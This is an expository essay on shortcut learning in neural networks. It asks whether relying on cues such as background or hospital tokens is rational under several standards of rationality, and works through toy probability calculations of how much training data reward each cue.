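# Whether shortcut learning in neural networks is rational cue use, and what that implies for forecasting generalization

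## What a shortcut is and why its status is disputed

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network reaches the right answers in a way its designers did not intend. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training. A network that sorts photographs of animals may recognize cows very well on grass but fail to recognize one on a beach. Most of the cows in its training photographs stood on grass, so grass alone was nearly enough to get the answer right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped cases like this from vision, language, game playing and hiring software under one name and treated them as a problem to overcome. Other researchers think that in much the same cases the network made good use of the data it had. Both groups can have a point because of what training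 does and does not require of a network.

### Training, loss and two kinds of test

Most of the standard cases come from supervised learning. The designers collect examples, say photographs, and attach to each one a label, which is the answer they want ("cow", "camel"). The network starts with random parameters and produces an answer for each example. A loss function turns the mismatch between answer and label into a number, and an optimizer then changes the parameters a little so that the number falls. This repeats, often millions of times. In symbols, training searches for a function f with a low value of

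R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is an input, Y its label, ℓ the loss, and E the average over the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the training examples come. The formula contains answers and labels. It contains nothing about how f gets from one to the other.

A network could reduce its loss by memorizing its training examples, so designers set aside a random part of the data and test on that. Researchers call this part an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test set because it comes from the same distribution as the training data. A good score on it supports a limited promise, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The promise doesn't cover cows on beaches if the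 training photographs contained hardly any. Measuring performance on those requires an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test set, whose examples come from a different distribution. The difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift.

A cue is any property of the input that helps predict the label, such as horns, a tail, the colour of the ground, or a scratch on the lens that appears more often with one label than another. Most papers call cues "features".

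### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example in which all the cues are easy to see. They trained a small network with three fully connected layers on images of either a star or a moon. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but because it had learned to go by position, its accuracy dropped to chance on images that broke the link between shape and position.

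Position is not a very simple cue here. Neither a shape's horizontal position nor its vertical position is informative alone, so a working rule has to combine the two. The network still learned that rule. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, would not have learned it because, as the authors note, its design blocks this shortcut. So whether a shortcut appears depends on the learner as well as the data.

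The paper uses this case to build a taxonomy of decision rules, where a decision rule is any mapping from inputs to answers. The taxonomy starts with every conceivable rule and discards some at each step until only the intended solution remains.

| Kind of rule | Training data | i.i.d. test | o.o.d. test | With stars and moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
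| Overfitting solution | works | fails | fails | look the image up in a memorized list |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | go by position, or count white pixels (moons are smaller) |
| Intended solution | works | works | works | go by shape |

No amount of i.i.d. data can distinguish the last two rows. "O.o.d. test" covers many different tests, and each shift exposes only the rules whose cue it disturbs. For example, if the experimenters vary the size of the shapes at random, counting pixels stops working, but a rule based on position still works.

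Whether a solution counts as a shortcut also depends on what people want from the network. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though they add that people often have clear expectations. Someone who wanted a position detector could train on the same images, get the same network, and be satisfied with it.

Current work on far larger systems uses the same logic. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robot-control models that receive their task in words and see the scene through a camera. In training, task A always comes with one irrelevant visual cue and task B with another. The test swaps the cues. The experimenters measure how often the robot attempts the task that matches the visual cue instead of the one named in the instruction. They report this share separately from the success rate, which is sensible because a robot can also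 fail a test trial for reasons unrelated to the cue.

### Rats and wet paint

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by distinguishing subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because rats have only crude colour vision. After much investigation, the researchers found that the rats were relying on the smell of the paint, which differed for each colour, rather than on sight. Once the researchers controlled for smell, the rats no longer seemed able to tell the colours apart.

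The story is thinly documented. The paper's footnote traces it to a conversation between one of its authors and the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the same authors, adds only that the laboratory was in Oxford. The story is better taken as an illustration than as data, though the general pattern is familiar to comparative psychologists, who call it unintended cue learning.

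The example is a good one because it is hard to say what the rats did wrong, since they got their rewards. The researchers were mistaken to infer that the rats saw colour because they picked the right one. Geirhos and colleagues are joking when they write that the rats "tricked" the experimenters, but the joke shows how easily we can accuse a learner of cheating by one measure when it has succeeded by another.

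### Shortcut, spurious correlation, confounder

The literature often uses "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "confounder" interchangeably, but distinguishing them makes the dispute easier to follow. A shortcut is a cue, or a rule based on it, that works on data like the training data but fails on other cases the designers care about. A spurious correlation, in statistics, is an association between two variables that arises from chance or a third variable, without either one causing the other. A confounder is a variable that causes two others and so produces an association between them.

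*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with a standard test problem in which a network must sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds. A bird's body and abilities are the confounder, because they influence where it lives and also determine which kind of bird it is. The resulting link between a watery background and the label "waterbird" is a spurious correlation, which exists in the data whether or not a network uses it and becomes a shortcut when one does. The survey also separates links that exist in the world, like this one, from links introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds.

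A spurious correlation can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon, and changing the tide would not change the light, yet a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. A spurious correlation can also be strong. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, formally defines a spurious correlation as one with an attribute that is not predictive of the label, but *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The stars and moons example supports this objection, because position predicted the label every time in training.

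### What the disagreement is about

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Training lowered the loss, which was all it was set up to do, but the loss did not express everything the designers wanted. The remaining dispute is about how to describe the result.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a network using a shortcut has learned and generalizes, but they call the result "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made an early and forceful case for the other view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer. They argue that because designers train classifiers solely to maximize accuracy, classifiers tend to use any signal that improves it. People find it natural to recognize a dog by its ears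 or tail, but nothing in training favours those cues over an invisible pattern that predicts the label just as well.

In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered each training image imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled, with dogs called cats, for example. Yet a fresh network trained on it reached good accuracy on unaltered test images. The imperceptible patterns must therefore be real cues that also hold in ordinary photographs. This is strong evidence that networks are not just picking up noise, but it does not show that they give each cue the weight it deserves, which is harder to settle.

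Even "failure" can refer to several complaints. One network learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the scan, and this predicted pneumonia reasonably well because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Bell and Wang ask what exactly is wrong with this rule. The objection could be that the token is irrelevant to the disease, that the rule fails at other hospitals, that no doctor would diagnose that way, or that patients might be harmed. In 287 papers on the subject, they found all four criteria in use, often several in one paper: 126 papers used generalization, 104 relevance, 80 harm and 53 similarity to humans. Only 12 used causation, the textbook meaning of "spurious". Bell and Wang also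 complain that papers using generalization rarely specify which new data they mean. This complaint seems fair, because no rule works on every possible distribution, so without that specification any correlation would count as spurious.

None of these yardsticks is the loss on the training distribution, and by that one the X-ray network did fairly well. So the two descriptions need not conflict. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show this for a case simple enough to permit a proof. Their model is a linear regression, in which each input has a core part x and a spurious part s. The label y depends on x alone, apart from noise; s correlates with x but adds nothing once x is known. To measure how far a trained model f leans on s, they replace x with an unrelated x̃ and compute

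C = Cov(f(x̃, s), y).

Any agreement with the old label that remains after the replacement must have come through s. Plain regression gives C = 0 on average. But with limited, noisy data, a penalty on large weights often lowers the test error, so practitioners commonly add one. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest i.i.d. test error lies in a range where C is positive and still rising, so the best-tuned model relies on the spurious part. This reliance limits how accurate the model can be on shifted data, where x and s vary independently. If outputs and true answers both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0 when C is 0 and 0.4 when C is 0.6. The proof covers only linear models with Gaussian data, although experiments on coloured digits and small photographs agreed with the theory. Within those limits, the model with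 the best penalty for data like the training data does worse than it might when conditions change.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish shortcuts that improve prediction on the training data from shortcuts that only predict as well as another rule. Some networks for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The surgeon may have known things that the photograph does not show, so even the best possible predictor on those data has to use the ink, although there will be no ink when the network is itself part of the diagnosis. In the example of the stars and moons, shape and position both predicted the label perfectly, so relying on either gave the same loss. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that several rules fit the training data equally well but differ on other data.

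When a task is underspecified, the shortcut and the intended rule both do what the loss rewards, so the loss cannot explain why the network learned one rather than the other. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the usual explanation, that the model takes the easier cue. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the easier cue as the better choice when examples are few. But D'Amour and colleagues report that training runs identical except for the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting parameters, can end in different shortcuts. If the choice of shortcut changes with the seed, it is hard to interpret as the best response to anything.

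Two questions remain. Could a shortcut count as rational, and if so, by what standard? If some do, would knowing this help predict what a network will do with data unlike its training data?

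## Choosing the standard by which a shortcut counts as rational

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people's errors of judgment are irrational, and much of that argument carries over to neural networks. In the classical view, a rational person takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Experiments from the late 1960s onward showed that people systematically depart from this ideal and from logic and probability theory. According to *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), some researchers took these cognitive biases as proof of irrationality, while others replied that the experimenters had chosen the wrong ideal because it left out the time and effort that thinking takes or the surroundings in which people normally decide.

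Calling a shortcut rational can mean several things, depending on the standard. A network can be compared with the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training distribution, the best guess a learner could make from a limited number of examples, the best rule its limited capacity allows, or the best rule for the setting where people will use it. The same network can meet some of these standards and fail others.

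### Lowest error on the training distribution

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the rule with the lowest possible expected error on the training distribution. For each input x it gives the label that is most probable given everything in x:

f*(x) = argmax_y P(Y = y | X = x).

The definition does not account for the data or computation a network needs. It also treats cues the same whether or not designers like them, so grass, ink and hospital tokens all count if they change the probabilities. A network fails this standard if some other rule makes fewer errors on fresh examples from the training distribution. It may have ignored a useful cue, or given weight to a cue that adds nothing to the others. The second kind of error produces shortcut bias, which is the network's reliance on a shortcut minus the Bayes-optimal classifier's reliance on it.

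Comparing behaviour with an ideal in order to explain it is the method of rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed for the human mind. Anderson, in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, gives six steps:

1. State precisely what the goals of the system are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the costs of computation.
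4. Derive the optimal behaviour from the first three steps.
5. Compare it with the experimental findings.
6. If the predictions are off, revise and repeat.

Anderson treated the claim that minds are optimal as a hypothesis, since evolution often fails to optimize. He proposed to judge it by how well theories based on it predict behaviour.

His main example was memory, which he compared to a library's search system. Suppose a person needs a particular memory A right now with probability P(A). Retrieving a memory that turns out to be useless has a cost C_P, and missing one that was needed has a cost C_R, usually much larger. The best policy is to go through memories from the most to the least probable and to stop when

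P(A) · C_R < (1 − P(A)) · C_P.

If missing a needed fact is nine times as bad as retrieving a useless one, the search should stop once P(A), the probability that the fact is needed, falls below one in ten. To estimate P(A), Anderson needed to know how past use of a fact predicts its future use. He could hardly follow people around to record this, so he borrowed a statistical model of library loans. From that model he derived roughly how people get faster with practice and how they forget.

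Someone who studies a network has an easier job. The loss function specifies what training rewards, and the training set is a sample of the environment that anyone with access can measure. The steps for which Anderson had to rely on library statistics are therefore the ones a machine learning researcher can do best.

### The best bet from a finite sample

A learner never has the training distribution itself, only a sample from it. Lieder and Griffiths allow for this by averaging over all the environments that the learner's information i leaves open. In simplified notation, the best rule is

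h* = argmax_h E_{E|i}[ U(h, E) − cost(h) ],

where U(h, E) is the expected utility of using rule h in environment E. With the cost set to zero, this gives a standard for judging bets. The average requires a prior, meaning a view of how likely each environment was before any data came in, so two people with different priors can disagree about whether the same bet was a good one.

A good bet sometimes ignores a cue that really is informative. Statisticians explain this by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

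error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far the predictions are off on average over many possible samples, variance is how much they vary between samples, and noise is what no rule could predict. Suppose a cue has variance 1, is unrelated to the other cues, and has a true weight of b in a linear rule. Leaving it out adds b² to the error through bias, while estimating its weight from n examples adds about σ²/n through variance, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The learner therefore does better without the cue when n is below roughly σ²/b², which is about 25 examples if σ² is 1 and b is 0.2.

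A learning procedure violates the finite-sample standard if another procedure, given samples of the same size, has a lower average error over the tasks in question. One bad result is weak evidence of a violation, because even a good procedure can do badly on some samples, so researchers have to repeat the training on many samples. They can also increase the sample size. If a network still relies on a useless cue when data are plentiful, that reliance is harder to justify as a cautious response to limited data.

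In Bombari and Mondelli's linear regression, this standard and the previous one lead to different conclusions. The best-tuned model's reliance on the spurious part of the input is an error by the standard of the Bayes-optimal rule, but it was the best bet available, at least among regressions with this kind of penalty. Marty and colleagues measure a similar trade-off as description length, in bits.

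### The best use of limited capacity

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a rational strategy has to suit the limits of the mind as well as the structure of the environment. He proposed that people often satisfice, or take the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff of the second gamble is above $5, this person may take it without looking at the other five.

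Simon called this bounded rationality, and later authors often used the phrase loosely, without specifying the bounds. Computer scientists gave it a sharper form. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths apply the idea to people under the name of resource rationality:

h* = argmax_{h ∈ H} ( E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h] ).

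Here H contains only the procedures that a brain can carry out, and the cost includes time and attention that the person could have spent on something else. The best procedure can involve little computation. Lieder and Griffiths report a calculation by Vul and colleagues of how many times a person should mentally simulate an action before choosing. One simulation is enough when carrying out the action takes at most three times as long as simulating it.

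In a neural network, the architecture corresponds to the machine and each setting of the parameters to a program. A network violates the capacity standard if the same architecture, with other parameters, could make fewer errors without using more computation. Under this standard, limited capacity or computation can justify a shortcut, but limited data can't. A useful check is to train the same architecture on data in which the shortcut carries no information. If it then learns the core cue well, it has enough capacity for that cue. The core cue may still have been slower to learn than the shortcut, which needs to be measured separately.

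### Good fit to the environment of use

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd took Simon's idea in another direction. Their theory of ecological rationality holds that people use simple heuristics that ignore most of the available information and work because they suit the environment. For example, a person asked whether Berlin or Hamburg has more inhabitants might choose Berlin because it is a capital, without considering anything else. This rule has the form of a shortcut because it relies on a single cue that usually goes with the answer.

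Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, report that Gigerenzer's group regards saved effort as a by-product of simple heuristics. The group sees accuracy as the main benefit and explains it by splitting prediction error into bias and variance. A rule with one cue has little to estimate, so chance patterns in a small sample hardly affect it. Fabi and Hagendorff cite work in which simple heuristics predicted the occurrence of infectious diseases better than more complex methods did. But the bias-variance argument shows only that using few cues can help, not which cues will stay predictive. For example, a rule that diagnoses pneumonia from the hospital's metal token uses only one cue, and it fails at other hospitals.

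Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, connect ecological rationality with a distinction between risk and open-world uncertainty. Under risk, the possible situations and outcomes are known, so it makes sense to look for the optimum. Under open-world uncertainty, some of them are unknown, so there may be no well-defined optimum. Fu and Sridharan think that deep networks suit risk and simple heuristics suit uncertainty, partly because a large number of adjustable parameters can lead to overfitting. This division is too simple for networks, many of which have more parameters than training examples and still predict well on new data. The distinction between risk and uncertainty still matters, because designers who cannot list the conditions under which a network will run cannot calculate the best rule for those conditions and can only test the network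 under some of them.

A network violates the environment standard if the same learner could have acquired a rule that works better where people actually use the network. Applying the standard therefore requires specifying where that is. Defenders of human heuristics argue that biases do harm mainly in artificial settings such as the laboratory, and that the same habits serve people well in the world they adapted to. The pattern is reversed for a network, because it adapted to a curated set of training data and runs into trouble in the world outside.

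The four standards give different verdicts even on cases as simple as those already described.

| Case | Lowest error on the training distribution | Best bet from the sample | Best use of capacity | Fit to the environment of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star or moon, answered by position | met, but shape does equally well | depends on the prior | met, if position costs no more than shape | violated if shapes can appear anywhere |
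| Skin cancer, using the surgeon's ink | met, if the surgeon knew more than the photograph shows | met, given enough marked examples | met, if no better rule fits in the network | violated where no surgeon has drawn on the skin |
| Bombari and Mondelli's best-tuned regression | violated, because the best rule ignores the spurious part | met, among regressions with this penalty | violated, because the same model could ignore it | violated where the two parts vary independently |

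### What changes when the learner is a frozen network

The theories of Simon, Anderson, Gigerenzer and Griffiths are about creatures that learn throughout their lives. In Lieder and Griffiths's equations, the world keeps changing while the agent thinks, time spent on one decision is unavailable for the next, and the agent keeps learning from the results. Very little of this applies to an ordinary image classifier. Its designers train it on stored photographs and then fix its parameters. After that, it usually carries out the same operations on every photograph, so an answer based on the grass around a cow takes as long as one based on the cow's shape. Any saving from the easier cue came earlier, as fewer examples, training steps or parameters.

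Fabi and Hagendorff list three limits on human intelligence that machines largely escape. People have little time and therefore little data, they have little computing power, and they cannot copy knowledge from one brain to another. The language model GPT-3 learned from so much text that a person would need about 5,000 years to speak it. Fabi and Hagendorff accept that saving effort matters less to a computer, and they base their case on accuracy in uncertain and changing conditions. They call their proposals tentative and concede that a system with nearly unlimited computing power and a closed problem, where little new ever happens, would presumably gain nothing from human biases. The forecasting studies they cite compare simple methods with complex ones, and do not show that the shortcuts networks happen to learn are helpful simplifications.

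The training-error standard applies to networks just as it does to animals, because it never included the effort of looking and thinking. The finite-sample standard also applies, but a frozen classifier's reliance on a cue may be sensible when training ends and a bad choice a year later. An animal may notice that its cue has stopped working. When the researchers in the maze story removed the smell of the paint, the rats could in principle have started to look for something else. A frozen classifier will keep using the token at a new hospital however often this leads to errors.

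The capacity standard applies to neural networks only in part. Their limits on parameters and training steps are real, and designers can look them up. But most classifiers use the same amount of computation for every decision, so a shortcut saves no computation at that point, and many of the explanations psychologists give for human shortcuts don't apply. Language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer are a partial exception, because they can use far more computation on one question than on another.

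The environment standard is still a good way to evaluate a network, but it explains far less about a network's behavior than about a person's. Gigerenzer could expect human heuristics to fit their surroundings because evolution and experience had shaped them. Lieder and Griffiths make the same assumption explicitly. Their method requires strong pressure over a long time, or enough relevant experience, and they expect problems where these are missing. Training on scans from a few hospitals puts no pressure on a network to work at another one. If it does work there, it does so either because the hospitals are alike or because the designers chose their data well.

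Lieder and Griffiths also argue that, even within the training distribution, adaptation narrows down the possible mechanisms only as far as performance depends on them. If many mechanisms perform almost equally well, the one that results need not be rational in their sense. Underspecified tasks like the stars and moons are the extreme case, because different mechanisms perform equally well in training. To explain the network's use of position as rational, one must show that using position took fewer computational resources or was favored by the prior.

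### Who or what is being called rational

A statement such as "the shortcut was rational" can refer to the training process, the finished network or the people who set up the training. In the human case, Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have mostly solved the optimization problem in the equations already, and that people apply the resulting heuristic rather than solving the problem before each decision. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) similarly argue in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that a match between behaviour and an optimal solution may explain why people behave that way, but does not imply that anyone computed the optimum.

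For most networks, then, the finite-sample standard applies to the training process, because training is what turns data into a rule. That process should be compared with other ways of learning from the same data. The finished classifier is only a rule and did not weigh any evidence, so calling it rational can only mean that few rules its architecture can represent would do better on a specified distribution.

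Some networks do learn after their parameters are fixed, and the question is harder for them. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model write thousands of small learning problems, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they eat. They then trained another network to learn each new problem from a few examples in its input, by changing its activations rather than its parameters. Earlier work had found that such networks come close to Bayes-optimal inference for the kind of problems they were trained on.

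In about 75 per cent of the generated problems of this type, the relation was a straight line, and most of the lines rose. The trained network learned rising lines better than falling ones, with a mean squared error of 0.53 against 0.93. People show the same preference. When people were asked to draw the curve they thought lay behind a set of points, the network matched their answers better than a similar network trained on problems from a hand-made recipe. Its error was 0.017 against 0.026 within the range of the points, and 0.022 against 0.042 beyond it. This shows that adapting to such problems is enough to produce human-like answers, though people may have arrived at theirs in another way. Both networks had the same kind of training, but they formed different expectations because the researchers gave them different problems. Expecting lines to rise is sensible for the first set of problems,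 but it would be a shortcut where most lines fall.

Only the people who choose the problems have goals beyond minimizing the loss. In the X-ray case, their mistake was to expect the same performance at new hospitals from a test that included only the old ones. The environment standard applies most naturally to human decisions like this one. But designers might reasonably accept a network that they know uses a shortcut if scans from more hospitals are very expensive and errors do little harm and are easy to catch.

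### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

The freedom to choose priors and penalties invites a serious objection, because any rule becomes optimal if it carries no penalty and every other rule carries an enormous one. Nobody would do this so crudely, but the psychologists Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that their colleagues were doing something similar with Bayesian models, which combine prior expectations with new evidence according to the rules of probability. Bowers and Davis complained that modellers adjusted the priors, the treatment of the evidence and the utilities after seeing the data, and then claimed that people were close to optimal.

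Bowers and Davis take one example from football. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet most of them jump early. Kickers score most often when they aim at the upper corners, yet they usually shoot low. Bar-Eli and colleagues explained both habits as optimal by including the players' feelings in the utility. Goalkeepers feel worse about a goal if they stood still than if they jumped, and kickers feel worse about missing the net than about having a shot saved. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable enough as psychology, but they object that if the players had done the opposite, the researchers could have called that optimal too, by counting only goals as utility.

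The case of perceived speed is more damaging, because the adjustment came after a failed prediction. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as in fog. Weiss and colleagues explained this with a prior expectation that things move slowly, which has more influence when the visual information is poor. They had no independent evidence for that prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects can seem to move faster at low contrast. Defenders of the model replied that it could fit this result too, with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

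*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that researchers may select the tasks and the versions of a model that suit their thesis. All of this could easily happen with neural networks. Suppose a network classifies by texture, and a researcher explains this by saying that texture must take little computation to extract. If the only evidence for that is that the network uses texture, the explanation is empty, because the researcher could have said the same about shape if the network had used shape.

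Griffiths and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis that optimal behaviour is undefined until someone specifies the problem, so the real content of a model of optimal behaviour is a set of claims about the problem, which can be wrong. One experiment can refute a specific model, they argued, but not the general framework or its competitors. They agreed that anyone who claims people are optimal at a task needs strong constraints on the assumptions. Their example was a study of everyday predictions in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected real statistics on the quantities in question and derived their predictions from those statistics.

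In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argued that a good fit is weak support for one set of assumptions if another set might fit just as well. They added that an optimal learner and a merely decent one will usually behave alike, since both use past experience. They wanted the models compared with serious rivals and tested on new predictions. Both sides accepted new predictions as a test, but Bowers and Davis still doubted that working out the optimal solution adds much to ordinary models of how the mind does a task.

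Lieder and Griffiths later applied the same discipline to cognitive limits. They write that behaviour must be optimal under the limits people actually have, not just under hypothetical ones. Researchers should therefore measure those limits separately where they can. Where they must estimate a limit from the behaviour itself, they should judge the model by how well it predicts phenomena it was not built to capture.

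Some work on human decisions has met this demand. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to derive the best strategy for choosing between bets when looking up each payoff has a cost. For low stakes and one very likely outcome, it produced a heuristic that nobody had described before: check what each bet pays in the likely outcome, and take the first bet that pays enough. In a later experiment, people used this heuristic on just the kind of problem for which it was optimal. The method doesn't excuse all behaviour, because it can also show where people fall short of the optimum. In studies of planning, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance between good decisions and time, and they agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. In simple perceptual decisions, they gathered more evidence than was worthwhile.

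Networks should be easier to test than people, since researchers can train the same architecture as often as they like. With the stars and moons, they could train one network on images in which only position predicts the label and another on images in which only shape does, and record how many examples and training steps each cue requires. They would do this before looking at the case to be explained, in which both cues predict the label. They could then make position predict the label only, say, 90 per cent of the time, and use the measurements to predict how much data the network should need before it switches to shape.

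An alternative, mechanical explanation is that training settles on whichever cue lowers the loss fastest at the start, whether or not it gives the best final performance. With little data, this account and the rational one may predict the same behavior. Their predictions differ when the faster cue is less accurate and the network has plenty of examples and enough time to learn the better one. A network that made good use of its data would then switch to the better cue instead of keeping the first one that worked.

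## Working out how much the training data reward each cue

How much a network should rely on a cue, given its training data, depends on how often the cue is right and how much it adds to the other cues. Anyone who knows the training distribution can calculate both. The calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic for small invented examples, but real photographs require experiments.

### Shape against background

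Suppose a collection of photographs contains equal numbers of cows and camels. For cows and camels alike, the animal's shape gives the right label 90 per cent of the time, and the background gives it 95 per cent of the time. The two cues go wrong independently, so a cow with a misleading shape is no more likely than any other cow to stand on sand.

When the cues disagree, one of two things has happened. Either the background is right and the shape is wrong, which has probability 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, or the shape is right and the background is wrong, which has probability 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The probability that the background is right is therefore

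0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 0.68.

The Bayes-optimal classifier always predicts the label that the background indicates. It gets 95 per cent of the photographs right, the same as a classifier that ignores shape. It labels a cow on a beach a camel because that is the more likely label in these data.

The usual training loss still rewards a network for learning shape, even though shape never changes which label the network ranks first. Most classifiers output a probability for each label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right one. With natural logarithms, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.20 for a network that uses only the background and 0.12 for one that uses both cues. The second network achieves this by giving the label that the background suggests a probability of 99.4 per cent when shape agrees and only 68 per cent when it doesn't.

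With a third cue, going by the background may no longer be ideal, even though the background is still the most predictive single cue. If the cues' errors are independent, each cue adds log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the evidence for the label it indicates, where ρ is the cue's predictivity. The background adds 2.94 and shape adds 2.20. Suppose the animal's coat, like its shape, indicates the right label 90 per cent of the time. Shape and coat together then add 4.39, which outweighs the background. When they agree with each other but not with the background, the label they indicate is right about 81 per cent of the time.

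Now suppose the owners of the two-cue classifier take it to a region where both animals are as likely to stand on grass as on sand. The rule that goes by background falls to 50 per cent, while a rule that goes by shape keeps its 90 per cent. If the chance of such a move is p, the background rule has the higher expected accuracy only when

0.95(1 − p) + 0.50p > 0.90, which means p < 0.05/0.45 = 1/9.

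The threshold is low because the background rule gains five points of accuracy if nothing changes and loses forty if the shift comes. It would fall to 1 in 18 if the link were reversed in the new region, so that the background was right only 5 per cent of the time. Owners who care more about avoiding a disaster than about average accuracy should set it lower again. The training photographs all come from the old region and contain no information about p, so the owners have to estimate it from what they know about where the classifier will be used.

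### Cues that go wrong together

In practice, cues are often wrong on the same examples. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) compares trained networks with the ideal in a setting that allows for this. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two numerical cues, a core cue z_c and a shortcut z_s. Within each class, both cues follow a bell curve with variance 1, centred on yμ_c for the core cue and yμ_s for the shortcut. For instance, the core cue could have predictivity 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, with a correlation of 0.6 between them within each class. Because of the correlation, an example with a misleading core cue tends to have a misleading shortcut too.

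A rule that uses only the sign of one cue is right with probability Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predictivity of 0.90 therefore requires μ_c ≈ 1.28, and one of 0.85 requires μ_s ≈ 1.04. For two bell-shaped classes with the same spread, the best rule is the sign of zᵀΣ⁻¹μ, a formula that Ilyas and colleagues also use in their theory of adversarial examples. Here Σ is the table of variances and correlations. In this case the formula gives the weights

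w_c = (μ_c − 0.6μ_s) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 1.03

w_s = (μ_s − 0.6μ_c) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.42.

The accuracy of the best rule is Φ(√(μ_c w_c + μ_s w_s)), or about 90.7 per cent. The core cue alone reaches 90.0 per cent, so the shortcut adds less than one percentage point, even though the best rule gives it about two fifths of the core cue's weight.

The gain is small because the cues are correlated. If they were uncorrelated within each class, the ideal weights would be 1.28 and 1.04, and accuracy would be about 95 per cent. At a correlation of about 0.81, the shortcut's ideal weight is zero, even though the shortcut alone is still right 85 per cent of the time. Above that, the weight is negative, because the shortcut is then most useful for subtracting the noise it shares with the core cue. A cue's predictivity alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a network should rely on it.

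Replacing each example's shortcut value with that of another example picked at random removes the link between shortcut and label. The last column below gives the accuracy, after this replacement, of rules that fall short of the ideal.

| Rule | Accuracy on the training distribution | Accuracy with shuffled shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Core cue only | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Ideal weights | 90.7% | 86.5% |
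| Equal weights | 90.2% | 75.9% |
| Shortcut only | 85.0% | 50.0% |

Giving the cues equal weight lowers accuracy by half a percentage point on the training distribution and by more than ten after the shuffle. An ordinary i.i.d. test would need many thousands of examples to distinguish the ideal rule from the equal-weight rule reliably, so a network can rely on a shortcut far more than the data justify and still score almost as well as the ideal rule. Because the difference on the training distribution is so small, training also does little to correct the weights. The ideal rule has higher expected accuracy than the core cue alone only if the chance of a shuffle is below about 17 per cent. This threshold is higher than 1 in 9 because the ideal rule does not rely heavily on the shortcut.

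### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers can't write down the distribution of real photographs, but they can isolate a cue, train a network on it alone, and test the network on ordinary images. The network's accuracy is a lower bound on the cue's predictivity, because a better learner might get more out of the same cue.

Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 relabelling experiment can be read this way. They define a cue as a function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If each label y is +1 or −1, the cue is useful when E[y·f(x)] is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful when E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] is also above zero, where δ is any change an attacker may make to the image. A useful cue that fails the second condition is non-robust.

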